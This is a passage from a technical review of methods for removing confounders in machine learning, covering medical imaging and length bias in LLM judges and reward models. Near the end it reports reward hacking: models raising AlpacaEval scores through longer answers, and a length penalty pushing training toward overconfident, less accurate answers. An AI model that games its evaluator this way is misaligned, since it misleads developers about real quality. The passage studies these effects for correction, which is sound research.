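3. Pass the rest, including the part related to the outcome, to the next layer.

The network repeats this throughout training, so the correction keeps up with the changing features. For a new patient, the layer uses a running average of β<sub>Z</sub> from training, so it needs the patient's confounders, such as age, but not the diagnosis.

Including Y in the regression serves much the same purpose as training CF-Net's confounder predictor on one outcome group. Chaibub Neto's method, described earlier, uses the same regression but applies it to the features of an already trained network.

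This suits a disease that changes the scan, but not every problem has that structure. In the worked example, where X = Z + U and Y = X + Z + noise, if the noise has variance 1, the best linear prediction of X from Z and Y is Y/2, so β<sub>Z</sub> is zero. The layer subtracts nothing, and a model that uses its output still learns a slope of 1.5 instead of 1. CF-Net's conditioning has the same limitation, because X and Z are already independent among cases with the same Y.

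#### A test with a known ceiling

Lu and colleagues tested the layer on 2,000 artificial images in two groups. In each image, the brightness of two spots was the intended signal and the brightness of a third was the confounder. Both ranged from 1 to 4 in one group and from 3 to 6 in the other. A network that uses only the intended signal has to guess when that signal is between 3 and 4, which is the case for a third of the images in each group. Its best possible accuracy is 1 − (1/3 × 1/2), or 83.3%. A network that also uses the confounder has to guess only when both values are in that range, so it can reach about 94.4%.

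The uncorrected network had an accuracy of 94.1%. With normalisation layers throughout the network, accuracy was 89.5% for batches of 200 images, 82.8% for batches of 1,000 and 83.4% for batches of 2,000 (the entire data set). Small batches give poor estimates of β<sub>Z</sub>, and subtracting the wrong multiple of the confounder leaves some of it in the features or adds more.

Putting the layer at several points in the network worked better than putting it only near the end. Lu and colleagues suggest that linear corrections separated by nonlinear steps can gradually remove nonlinear effects too.

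Lu and colleagues had mixed results on real brain scans from the same three studies that Vento and colleagues used. When they replaced the standard normalisation layers with their own, a measure of the relationship between features and site fell from 0.30 to 0.06. Average accuracy across the four groups rose only from 45.6% to 47.5%, but accuracy changed much more in some groups. The network correctly identified 42% of healthy people, up from 10%, but only 32% of people with HIV alone, down from 62%.

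In another experiment, the network had to recognise actions in videos, with the scene as the confounder. The layer weakened the relationship between the features and the scene, but average precision fell from 42.4% to 40.3%. Lu and colleagues note that the scene can be useful evidence about the action, so the correction may have removed real signal as well as a shortcut.

#### The penalty version

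Vento and colleagues removed the dependence on large batches by having the network learn β during training. Training alternates between updating β so that the confounders better predict the features and updating the network to make better predictions from what remains of the features. Each batch changes β only slightly, so β reflects all the training data.

On the scans from three studies, the penalty version did better than the original layer, especially with small batches:

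| Method | Accuracy, batches of 20 | Accuracy, batches of 240 | Correlation with age, batches of 20 | Correlation with age, batches of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 48.8% | 43.5% | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Metadata normalisation | 41.2% | 46.2% | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Penalty version | 51.3% | 51.9% | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The remaining correlation with age does not necessarily mean that the correction failed. The four groups differ in age, so even perfect diagnoses would correlate with age.

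#### The recursive version

Shah, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization*, report that the penalty version is hard to tune and that its results vary between runs. Their own layer estimates β by recursive least squares, which updates a regression with each new example instead of fitting it again. An ordinary regression computes:

β = R<sup>−1</sup>Q, where R = Σ xx<sup>T</sup> and Q = Σ xF

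Here x lists an example's confounders and outcome, F is its feature, and Σ sums over all examples. A new example adds one term to each sum, and a standard formula updates R<sup>−1</sup> without inverting the matrix again. The layer can therefore learn from data that arrive over several years. It also works in vision transformers, which are poorly suited to calculations across a whole batch.

The network changes during training, so Q contains features from earlier versions of the network. Shah and colleagues treated Q as an estimate and found that it worked well in practice.

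They compared the methods on 10,686 brain scans from ABCD, a large American study of child development. The task was again to recognise sex, with puberty as the confounder. The last two columns show how strongly the features are related to puberty within each sex, where 0 means no relationship.

| Method | Accuracy | Relationship with puberty, boys | Relationship with puberty, girls |
|---|---|---|---|
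| Uncorrected | 86.9% | 0.013 | 0.022 |
| Puberty regressed out of the pixels | 84.9% | 0.017 | 0.024 |
| Adversarial training | 81.6% | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| Metadata normalisation | 87.6% | 0.033 | 0.062 |
| Penalty version | 86.4% | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| Recursive version | 85.1% | 0.010 | 0.009 |

The original layer strengthened the relationship with puberty, which Shah and colleagues attribute to the small batches of 128 scans. Regressing puberty out of the pixels did not weaken it either. The recursive version lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points but made the network about equally good at recognising boys (85.0%) and girls (85.2%), whereas the uncorrected network recognised 85.4% of boys and 88.3% of girls. The recursive version was not best on every measure, because the penalty version removed more information about puberty among boys.

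The researchers also trained networks in stages, with different data in each stage. In a test on 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, the patients were young in the early stages and older in the later ones. After the last stage, a single recursive layer near the end of the network reduced the relationship between features and age from 0.086 to 0.048, while accuracy fell from 71.0% to 69.2%. More correction is not always better, since adding the layer to every block of the transformer reduced accuracy to between 53% and 55%.

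The network with the recursive layer kept more of what it had learned in earlier stages, but the amount varied greatly between stages. On stages it had not yet reached, it was 40% accurate, compared with 51% for the uncorrected network. Some of the uncorrected network's advantage may have come from using age. In a similar experiment on Alzheimer's disease, the recursive version weakened the relationship between the learned features and age and sex in all three diagnostic groups, while the penalty version hardly changed it among people with the disease.

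#### Giving the confounder its own features

Some newer methods keep the confounder but try to separate its features from those of the disease. *Decoupling Disease, Covariates, and Individual Variability* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents MedIDL, a network with three sets of features: one for the disease, one for recorded variables such as age and site, and one for other differences between people. Training gives people of similar age similar features in the second set, and requires the three sets together to reconstruct the input.

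However, the training objective has no term that penalises information about age in the disease features. If age helps to predict the diagnosis, the network can store that information in both places. Zhang and colleagues report higher accuracy than other methods on seven data sets, but accuracy alone does not show that a network has stopped using a confounder.

*Artemis* (Dai, Du and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. The method adjusts the features of each brain region separately, because age affects some regions more than others. On one data set, accuracy in recognising mild cognitive impairment rose from 63.4% to 84.3%. But the method uses each person's age and sex to decide how much to suppress each feature, which also gives the network that information. The test was ordinary cross-validation, where age and sex can help to predict the diagnosis, so the improvement could come from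 using the confounders instead of removing them.

### Erasing the confounder after training

When a large pretrained network is impractical to retrain, researchers can still erase a confounder from its features and then fit a new last layer.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the confounder from the network's features. It then removes the directions in feature space that the classifier uses by setting every example to the same value along them. It repeats both steps on what remains until the confounder is hard to predict or the researcher decides that removing more would damage the features too much.

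In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) found a way to remove the confounder from the features in one step. They proved that no linear classifier can predict a category better than a constant guess if, and only if, every category has the same average features. A linear classifier's average output for a group depends only on the group's average features. If two hospitals have the same average features, the classifier's average output is the same for both, and variation around that average only adds error.

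LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the averages equal as follows:

1. Rescale and rotate the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
2. Remove the directions that correlate with the confounder.
3. Undo the rescaling and rotation.

This correction changes the features less, measured by average squared change, than any other linear correction that makes the averages equal. For a confounder with two categories, it removes a single direction.

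Unlike regressing out, LEACE does not need the confounder's value for new patients. The corrected features depend only on the original ones, so the correction cannot add information about the confounder. However, LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers and the data used to fit the correction. As with regressing out, a neural network can still tell two scanners apart if they differ in noise.

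#### Erasing within outcome groups

Removing a confounder from learned features also raises the question of whether to condition on the outcome. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when hospitals share learned features instead of images. This saves storage and computing, but the features can still reveal private facts about patients. The main example is a network that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat pneumothorax with a chest tube, so the tube is strongly related to the diagnosis.

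They proved that if a diagnosis and a confounder are related, no correction can do all three of the following:

- prevent linear classifiers from detecting the confounder in the whole sample
- prevent them from detecting it among people with the same diagnosis
- preserve any linear signal about the diagnosis

Suppose that half of the people have the condition, and that 80% of patients but only 20% of the others have a tube. One feature, D, is 1 for patients and 0 for everyone else. Another, T, is 1 for people with a tube and 0 for people without one. The average of D is 0.8 among people with a tube and 0.2 among people without one, so LEACE cannot leave D as it is. The only combination of the two features with equal averages is D − 0.6T, or a multiple of it:

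| | No tube | Tube |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1 | 0.4 |
| Everyone else | 0 | −0.6 |

Weighted by the number of people in each cell, both columns average 0.2, so a linear classifier cannot detect the tube in the whole sample. But among patients alone, or among everyone else, the score is enough to tell exactly who has a tube. Erasing T and keeping D would be better for diagnosis. D still helps to predict who has a tube, but only because it indicates who is ill.

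He and colleagues built a version of LEACE that makes the averages equal within each diagnosis group. On real chest X-rays, ordinary LEACE made the diagnosis harder to predict, and the tube could still be detected among people with the same diagnosis. The new version recovered most of the lost accuracy without making the tube much easier to detect within those groups. It must be fitted on data labeled with both the diagnosis and the confounder, but it can be applied to a new patient without either label.

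### A test on 17 brain-scan data sets

If a confounder made a model fail on data from elsewhere, erasing it should help. Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure in Brain MRI*, tested this with 4,167 scans from 17 public data sets. They compared eight ways to turn a scan into features. One was a list of 26 simple image statistics, and the other seven were networks, including one with random weights and four foundation models.

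The task was to recognise the type of MRI scan, such as T1 or T2. The same tissues differ in brightness from one type to another. Within a single data set, a linear classifier could identify the type from any of the representations, with a balanced accuracy of 0.84 to 0.97. When the researchers trained it on 16 data sets and tested it on the remaining one, its balanced accuracy fell to between 0.44 and 0.72, compared with 0.25 for guessing.

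The features also revealed which data set a scan came from, with a score of 0.84 to 0.95. Luu and Tuchinov tried to remove this information with INLP, LEACE, adversarial training and CORAL (correlation alignment). CORAL shifts and rescales each data set's features so that their averages, variances and correlations match those of the full training data.

The table first shows how well a classifier could identify the data set before and after LEACE. It then shows how well predictions of the scan type transferred to an unseen data set before and after each method.

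| Representation | Data set identified: before, after LEACE | Transfer before | After INLP | After LEACE | After CORAL | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple image statistics | 0.92, 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Untrained network | 0.94, 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| MedicalNet | 0.94, 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| SwinUNETR | 0.91, 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
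| BrainIAC | 0.84, 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| BrainFM | 0.93, 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 3DINO | 0.95, 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| SAM-Med3D | 0.93, 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

LEACE removed most of the information about the data set from the seven networks, and CORAL removed more. INLP and adversarial training left much of it in place. But none of the 32 combinations of method and representation significantly improved transfer, and seven significantly reduced it. The study had only ten data sets that contained several types of scan, so it could have missed a small improvement, but average transfer rose in only one combination, by 0.02.

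#### Why erasure did not help

Luu and Tuchinov tested three possible reasons why the classifier failed on unseen data sets. One was that the features revealed which data set an input came from. This explanation does not fit the results, because 3DINO's features revealed the data set most clearly and also transferred best.

Another possibility was that each data set's features were shifted by a constant amount, for example because one scanner made every image brighter. If so, subtracting each data set's average would have solved the problem, but it made no significant difference for any representation, even when the researchers used the true scan types to account for the different mix of scans in each data set.

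The remaining explanation was that the difference between scan types points in different directions in different data sets. Luu and Tuchinov measured this using the angle between the directions in the unseen data set and their average in the training data. The classifier tended to transfer better when the directions agreed more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.60. But agreement alone did not ensure good transfer, since BrainIAC's directions agreed fairly well and it still transferred poorly. The differences between its scan types were small compared with the variation within each type.

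Erasure cannot repair this and may make it worse. Suppose, for example, that T1 scans have identical features in three data sets, while T2 scans differ from them only in feature 1 in data set A, only in feature 2 in B and only in feature 3 in C. If A and B each contain both types, their average scans differ in features 1 and 2, so these features help to identify the data set. Erasing this difference removes part of what separates T1 from T2 in both A and B. A classifier trained on A and B still does not learn that feature 3 can separate the types, so it fails on C.

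The measurements fit this account. LEACE lowered the score for recognising the scan type within the training data by 0.14 to 0.24 across the seven networks. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it by only 0.01 to 0.05, so the drop came from removing the directions that identified the data set. For transfer to unseen data sets, neither INLP nor LEACE did significantly better than removing random directions in any of the networks.

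LEACE erased information about which data set a scan came from without accounting for scan type, although seven of the 17 data sets contained only one type. If He and colleagues are right, some loss of content was therefore unavoidable. A version that compares only scans of the same type might preserve more.

The original training did help. Only 3DINO and SAM-Med3D, which had learned from large collections of scans of many organs, transferred clearly better than the untrained network, while the two foundation models trained specifically on brain scans did not. To check whether 3DINO's design explained its result, the researchers gave it random weights, and its score fell from 0.72 to 0.50. The way they scaled the images accounted for only part of its advantage.

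The study shows that researchers can remove nearly all linear information about a data set without making a model work better elsewhere. The result might not hold for disease, which is harder to predict than scan type, or for a fine-tuned network instead of a linear classifier on fixed features.

#### An exception

Luu and Tuchinov also tried to predict sex, which ten of the data sets recorded. Transfer was again poor, with scores of 0.51 to 0.69, where guessing gives 0.5. LEACE did not raise any representation's score by more than 0.01. CORAL significantly raised the score of the simple image statistics, from 0.51 to 0.65, but did not significantly help any of the networks.

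Subtracting each data set's average had already raised the same score from 0.51 to 0.61, so part of the problem was a constant shift, which CORAL can correct. Researchers with several labelled data sets can try this subtraction first. If it does not help a model on an unseen data set, the more elaborate alignment is unlikely to help either.

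## How does a confounder enter the model as a control variable?

Instead of removing the confounder, researchers can keep it in the model and give it a term of its own, so that the model does not attribute the confounder's effect to the input. This is standard practice in ordinary regression. Suppose that the risk of dementia depends on a person's age and on whether a scan shows shrinkage:

| | No shrinkage | Shrinkage |
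|---|---|---|
| Age 60 | 2% | 12% |
| Age 80 | 10% | 20% |

Shrinkage adds 10 percentage points to the risk at either age, and being 80 adds 8 points with or without shrinkage. If 80% of the people with shrinkage are 80 years old, but only 20% of those without it are, the average risk is 18.4% with shrinkage and 3.6% without. A model given only the scan would attribute the whole 14.8-point difference to shrinkage, although 4.8 points of it come from age. A regression with one term for shrinkage and another for age recovers the correct 10 and 8 points, because it compares people of the same age.

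The deep learning version uses the additive model from earlier, E[Y | X, Z] = β<sub>0</sub> + f<sub>X</sub>(X) + f<sub>Z</sub>(Z). A network computes f<sub>X</sub> from the scan, and f<sub>Z</sub> is a simpler function of age, such as a straight line.

### Why age cannot just be another input

A simpler idea is to give one network both the scan and the person's age. The network may predict well, but its later layers mix the two inputs, so no part of it represents the effect of the scan alone.

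A researcher could try to isolate that effect by running the same scan through the network with many different ages and averaging the predictions. This would work if the effects were additive and the network had learned the correct expected outcome for every combination of scan and age. But a scan contains much of the information about a person's age, so the network can take age from the scan, from the age input or from both, and fit the training data about equally well. The averaging also requires predictions for combinations that rarely occur, such as a typical 80-year-old's scan with an age input of 50. When Pfeuffer and colleagues tried this on brain scans, the network could not separate the two effects.

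### From additive models to semi-structured networks

Statisticians have used generalised additive models since the 1980s. These models have the form:

g(E[Y]) = β<sub>0</sub> + f<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>) + f<sub>2</sub>(x<sub>2</sub>) + … + f<sub>K</sub>(x<sub>K</sub>)

Each f is a function of one variable. The link function g converts the expected outcome to a scale on which the effects add up, such as log-odds for a yes-or-no outcome. The first models used smooth curves called splines for f, and later ones used decision trees, which can also represent sudden jumps.

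In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) replaced each curve with a small neural network that receives only one variable. They trained these networks together and shifted each one's output so that it averaged zero over the training data. A user can then plot every curve and see exactly how the model computes a prediction. Additivity reduces accuracy somewhat. In predictions of Californian house prices, the typical error was 0.56 for the neural additive model, 0.73 for linear regression and 0.49 for an unrestricted network.

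Neural additive models were designed for inputs that are single numbers, such as income or age. *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression* (Rügamer, Kolb and Klein, 2020) added an ordinary regression to a deep network that can also take images. In such a semi-structured network, age can have a coefficient that a researcher can read directly, while the deep network processes a scan.

### Concurvity

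A flexible network can reproduce the regression term. *deepregression* (2021), which describes software for these models, gives an example in which the outcome is 2x plus noise, and both a linear term and a network receive x. The linear term could contribute 2x and the network nothing, or the linear term could contribute 5x and the network −3x. Both combinations give the same predictions, so the data cannot determine which coefficient is correct.

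This problem is called concurvity. It occurs when a function of one input equals, or nearly equals, a combination of functions of the others, which can happen even if the inputs are uncorrelated. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two uncorrelated inputs, a normally distributed number W and its absolute value |W|, where the outcome is also |W|. A network that receives W can compute |W|, and in a neural additive model trained on these data, the terms for the two inputs had a correlation of 0.92.

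Pfeuffer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of concurvity. The first, population concurvity, exists in the population the data are drawn from. For example, if pen marks are always visible in the photographs, the image fully determines this confounder, and no amount of data can separate the mark's direct effect from that of the rest of the image.

Empirical concurvity is a property of the sample and the model. Suppose a network is flexible enough to memorise the ages of all 1,000 people in its training set. It can then add any multiple of age to its output while the age term subtracts the same amount, without changing the training error. This can happen even if scans and ages are unrelated in the population. More data helps, but a more flexible network needs more of it.

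### How much concurvity can amplify errors

Even without perfect concurvity, a strong relationship between input and confounder makes their effects harder to separate. Let ρ be their maximal correlation, the highest correlation between any function of the input and any function of the confounder. It is 0 only if the two are independent, and 1 under population concurvity. Pfeuffer and colleagues proved that, if ρ is below 1:

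mean squared error of the input's estimated effect ≤ 1/(1 − ρ²) × mean squared error of the prediction

Here, the prediction's error means its distance from the true expected outcome in the whole population, so it excludes noise in individual outcomes. A low error on the training data does not guarantee that this error is small.

To see where the factor comes from, let u be the error in the input's estimated effect and v the error in the confounder's. Apart from any error in the constant, the prediction is off by u + v, so two large errors can nearly cancel out. If a and b are the typical sizes of u and v (the square roots of their average squares), the correlation between them can't be below −ρ. Therefore:

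E[(u + v)²] ≥ a² − 2ρab + b² = (1 − ρ²)a² + (b − ρa)² ≥ (1 − ρ²)a²

Dividing by 1 − ρ² gives the result. The square root of the factor applies to the typical error:

| Maximal correlation ρ | Largest factor for the mean squared error | Largest factor for the typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 2.29 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 3.20 |

If predictions of risk are typically off by 2 percentage points, the estimated effect of the scan could be off by up to 2.3 points when ρ is 0.5 and up to 4.6 points when ρ is 0.9. The actual error may be smaller.

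The last row is realistic for brain scans. If the correlation of 0.95 between estimated and true age in the HIV study also holds for new people, ρ is at least that high.

### Remedies that estimate something else

Rügamer and colleagues make the split unique by regressing the structured variables, such as age, out of the network's features, a step called orthogonalisation. Any effect that the scan and age share linearly is then attributed to the age term.

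Orthogonalisation gives a definite answer, but not the direct effects. In the earlier worked example, where X = Z + U and Y = X + Z + noise, the direct effects are X and Z. Orthogonalising X with respect to Z instead attributes U to the network, which is the residual effect of the input, and 2Z to the confounder, which is its total effect.

*A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks* (Rügamer, 2023) also describes practical problems with orthogonalising during training. If a training batch has fewer cases than structured variables, orthogonalisation removes the network's entire contribution. A case's prediction can also depend on which other cases are in its batch. Rügamer instead trains the network without this constraint, then orthogonalises its output and moves the linear part to the structured term, which leaves the predictions unchanged. This works even if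 training split the effects arbitrarily between the network and the structured term, because the method needs only their sum.

Siems and colleagues instead penalize correlation between the model's terms by adding its average absolute value to the training loss. In the example with W and |W|, this lowered the correlation from 0.92 to −0.03. But true effects can be correlated, as in the worked example, where the direct effects X and Z have a correlation of 0.71. A penalty strong enough to remove that correlation rules out the correct answer.

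Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) note in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that uncorrelated terms can still depend on each other nonlinearly. They also show that predicting well does not mean a model has the right variables. In one simulation, they replaced a variable that directly affected the outcome with one that affected it only through other variables, and the typical error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539.

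### Refitting the last layer with a control variable

Pfeuffer and colleagues estimate the direct effect by fitting the confounder's term together with only the network's last layer. Their method has six steps:

1. Divide the training data into two parts, A and B.
2. Train an ordinary network on A to predict the outcome from the scans alone. Keep its backbone and discard its last layer.
3. Use the backbone to compute the learned features φ of every scan in B.
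4. Fit a new last layer on B, with the confounder as a control variable: Y = β<sub>0</sub> + φ<sup>T</sup>β<sub>X</sub> + f<sub>Z</sub>(Z) + error. Here β<sub>X</sub> lists the weights of the features. The fit minimises the squared error plus a ridge penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights in β<sub>X</sub>. Choose λ by testing several values on validation data.
5. Swap A and B, repeat steps 2 to 4, and average the two fitted models. This is called cross-fitting.
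6. To make a prediction for a new scan, average the model's predictions over the ages in the training data instead of using the person's own age. This is the marginalised prediction.

The result can be unbiased even though the backbone in step 2 learns from confounded data. Suppose the backbone in the worked example has learned the single feature 1.5X, which includes the omitted variable bias. Without a penalty, regressing Y on this feature and Z in part B gives the feature a weight of 2/3 and Z a weight of 1. The estimated effect of the input is then 2/3 × 1.5X = X, which is correct.

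Like deep feature reweighting, the refit can only reweight features the backbone has learned, so it requires that some weighted sum of those features be able to represent the direct effect. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that, for a given backbone, the refitted weights approach the correct values as the data grow, but they don't prove that the backbone meets this requirement.

Step 4 gives the same weights as regressing the confounder out of both the features and the outcome and then fitting a ridge regression, because the penalty does not apply to the confounder's term. The method then applies these weights to the original features, which keeps the mediated part of the scan's effect. Applying them to the corrected features instead gives the residual effect, so a researcher can obtain both effects from one fit.

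#### What happens if a step is left out

**The two stages need separate data.** A backbone partly memorises the outcomes it was trained on, so its features predict outcomes better for those people than for new ones. If the last layer is refitted on the same people, the features leave too little for the age term to explain, and the model still attributes part of age's direct effect to the scan.

The network that Pfeuffer and colleagues used for brain scans has 2,048 features in its last layer. With fewer cases than features, the features can usually fit every outcome and every age exactly, so the split between scan and age is again arbitrary. The ridge penalty selects a single solution. It also shrinks the estimated effect of the scan, but this matters less as the sample grows.

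A single split uses half of the data to train the backbone and the other half to train the last layer. Cross-fitting also swaps the halves, so that every case contributes to both stages. With three parts, each backbone can train on two thirds of the data, but each last layer is then refit on only one third. Cross-fitting comes from double machine learning, which estimates one effect of interest while controlling for many other variables.

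**Marginalisation.** Without step 6, the prediction includes the effect of the person's own age, which can mislead where age and disease are related differently.

For a continuous outcome, the marginalised prediction is β<sub>0</sub> + f<sub>X</sub>(X), because the effects of age average to zero. For a yes-or-no outcome, the model has to average the probabilities across ages. Suppose the constant and the scan together give log-odds of 1, and the age term is −2, 0 or 2 for three equally common ages. The log-odds are −1, 1 and 3, or probabilities of 27%, 73% and 95%. The marginalised prediction is their average, 65%.

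If patients at a new clinic have a different mix of ages, the researcher can average over those ages instead. This changes the probabilities but not how the model ranks patients, because a larger scan effect raises the probability at every age.

### Limits of the method

A control variable has to be recorded. If nobody knows which scanner produced an image, the model cannot include a term for it.

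Measuring the confounder inaccurately leaves part of the bias in place. In the worked example, suppose the researcher observes Z + V instead of Z, where V is noise with variance 1 that is independent of everything else. The best estimate of Z given both X and this measurement is a third of their sum. The estimated slope of X is therefore 1.33, compared with 1.5 without a control variable and 1 with a perfect one. A larger sample does not reduce this bias.

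The confounder's term must also have the right form. Suppose X = Z + U as before, but the direct effect of the confounder is Z² − 1, so that both high and low values of Z raise the outcome. A straight line in Z cannot represent any of this effect, so a flexible network would learn X + X²/4 − 1/2 instead of X, even with Z as a linear control variable. A spline in Z can represent the effect, although a more flexible term needs more data.

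The model allows no interactions between the input and the confounder. If shrinkage raises the risk more at 60 than at 80, a single f<sub>X</sub> gives an average effect that may be wrong at both ages. Zhang, Martinelli and John describe additive models that include interactions between pairs of variables. However, the number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of variables, and an interaction term can absorb effects that belong to the separate terms.

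If the image fully reveals the confounder, as with the pen mark, the method can recover the image's residual effect but not its direct effect.

### Answer length when language models are judged

Researchers have also used control variables to evaluate language models. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a model answers 805 instructions, and a version of GPT-4 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The score is the win rate, the average probability that the judge picks the evaluated model's answer. But the judge tends to pick longer answers, so a model can raise its score just by giving longer answers.

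Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression in which the log-odds of winning are the sum of three terms:

- **Model:** how good the evaluated model is compared with the baseline.
- **Length:** φ · tanh(d), where d is the difference in length divided by its standard deviation, and φ is a fitted coefficient. The tanh function levels off, so extra length matters less once the difference is large.
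- **Instruction:** how difficult the instruction is, and how much this affects each model.

The method then sets the length term to zero and averages the resulting probabilities. This fixes the control variable at one value, equal length, instead of averaging over its distribution.

"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval: A Simple Way to Debias Automatic Evaluators" tested length control by asking models to be either concise or detailed. The win rate of the baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, ranged from 22.9% with concise answers to 64.3% with detailed ones without length control, and from 41.9% to 51.6% with it. Across the models tested, the relative variation between the prompts fell from 25% to 10%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers from anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, based on 38 models (p = 0.07).

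The choice of model affects answer length, so length is a mediator here. Removing its effect also removes any advantage a model has because its longer answers are more complete. The higher correlation with human votes suggests that the correction removed more bias than real quality, although people may also favour long answers.

#### When length and quality coincide

Concurvity can also affect this regression. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Because all the short answers were now bad, the regression could attribute their losses to length instead of to the model. The win rate was 3.7% without length control but 25.9% with it.

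Adding a weak penalty on the length coefficient reduced the problem, because the model term then explains as much as possible first. This lowered the win rate to 12.2% and hardly changed the scores of honest models. The penalty applies to the control variable, whereas Pfeuffer and colleagues penalise the input weights. When the data do not determine how to split the shared effect between the terms, the penalty influences which term receives it.

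The regression also needs both long and short answers from every model. AlpacaEval does not check for this, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out. If a model's answers are always long, the estimate for equal length is an extrapolation.

Balancing has the same weakness. Dubois and colleagues also tried balancing by averaging the win rates for answers longer and shorter than the baseline's. The balanced win rate had a correlation of 0.95 with Chatbot Arena, but cutting the answers short raised it by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 points for the penalised regression.

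### Length bias in reward models

Length bias matters more when developers use a score for training. They often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train a language model to produce answers with high rewards. If the reward model gives longer answers higher rewards, the language model learns to write longer answers.

*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) uses answer length as a control variable. It splits the reward into a quality part and a part proportional to length, and fits both during training. It also balances the lengths of the training examples. Other features could also serve as control variables, such as the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold markers, which *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures in addition to length.

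Some recent reward models have the opposite bias, against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. Each model compared an incorrect answer with a correct one, which was either concise (about 171 words) or padded (about 477 words). An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, chose the correct answer less often when it was padded.

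Fein and colleagues calculated the average difference between each model's learned features for padded and concise answers, and reduced both biases by removing that direction from the features. They also found that reward models give lower scores to answers that express uncertainty. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure".

This second bias can become more important when developers correct for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with a reward that subtracted a fixed amount for every 100 tokens (pieces of words) in an answer. They compared the strongest penalty with no penalty:

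| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty led training to increase confidence instead of length, since hedging adds words and reward models give it lower scores. The comparison shows that the penalty caused both the extra confidence and the loss of accuracy, but not that the confidence caused the loss. The penalty was a fixed amount, whereas a control variable's coefficient is estimated from the data.

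An estimated correction can fail too. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that fits a curve relating reward to length and subtracts it. Across all answers to the AlpacaEval instructions, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But developers use rewards to choose between answers to the same instruction. Among those answers, the corrected rewards from the four newest reward models now tended to be higher for shorter answers, and for three of these models the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

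Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias to another feature or removes real quality. Researchers therefore also have to examine the answers that a language model produces after training on the corrected reward, or those that the reward selects, and measure features such as confidence and flattery as well as length. None of the 30 published works on such corrections that they surveyed reported enough of this evidence to show that its correction had succeeded.

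## Which approach does better when they are compared on the same data?

Few studies test both data correction and model correction on the same people. Rao and colleagues compared the two using brain scans, but used linear models instead of neural networks.

### Regressing out or adding a predictor

They compared four ways to handle a confounder:

- ignore it and use only the scans
- regress it out of every image feature
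- add it to the scans as an extra predictor
- leave it out of the model but weight the training examples

The last method weights each person by P(Y)/P(Y | Z), which is how common their outcome is overall divided by how common it is among people with the same value of the confounder. If men in the sample tend to have high scores, a man with a low score gets a larger weight.

In one experiment, the models predicted scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test used to assess dementia, with sex as the confounder. Rao and colleagues started with 400 people, in whom men and women had similar scores. They drew training samples of 100 people in which men scored higher than women, then tested the models on 200 other people, in whom the sexes had similar scores. In the other experiment, the models predicted age, with the hospital as the confounder. Each training sample had 80 people,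 and those scanned at Guy's Hospital were older than those scanned at Hammersmith Hospital. Each test set had 136 people, with similar ages at both hospitals.

The table gives averages over eight training samples. The "gap" columns show how much the squared error differed between men and women, or between the hospitals, among people with similar outcomes.

| Method | Squared error, test score | Gap between sexes | Squared error, age | Gap between hospitals |
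|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans only | 8.02 | 4.79 | 30.08 | 5.47 |
| Confounder regressed out | 7.94 | 6.20 | 31.66 | 15.97 |
| Confounder as extra predictor | 8.43 | 4.84 | 31.54 | 8.86 |
| Weighted examples | 8.02 | 4.56 | 29.91 | 5.28 |

No correction beat the uncorrected model in both experiments, and the differences were small. For example, the typical error in predicted age was 5.5 to 5.6 years with all four methods. All four did better when the training samples had no artificial link between confounder and outcome, so a representative sample helped more consistently than any correction.

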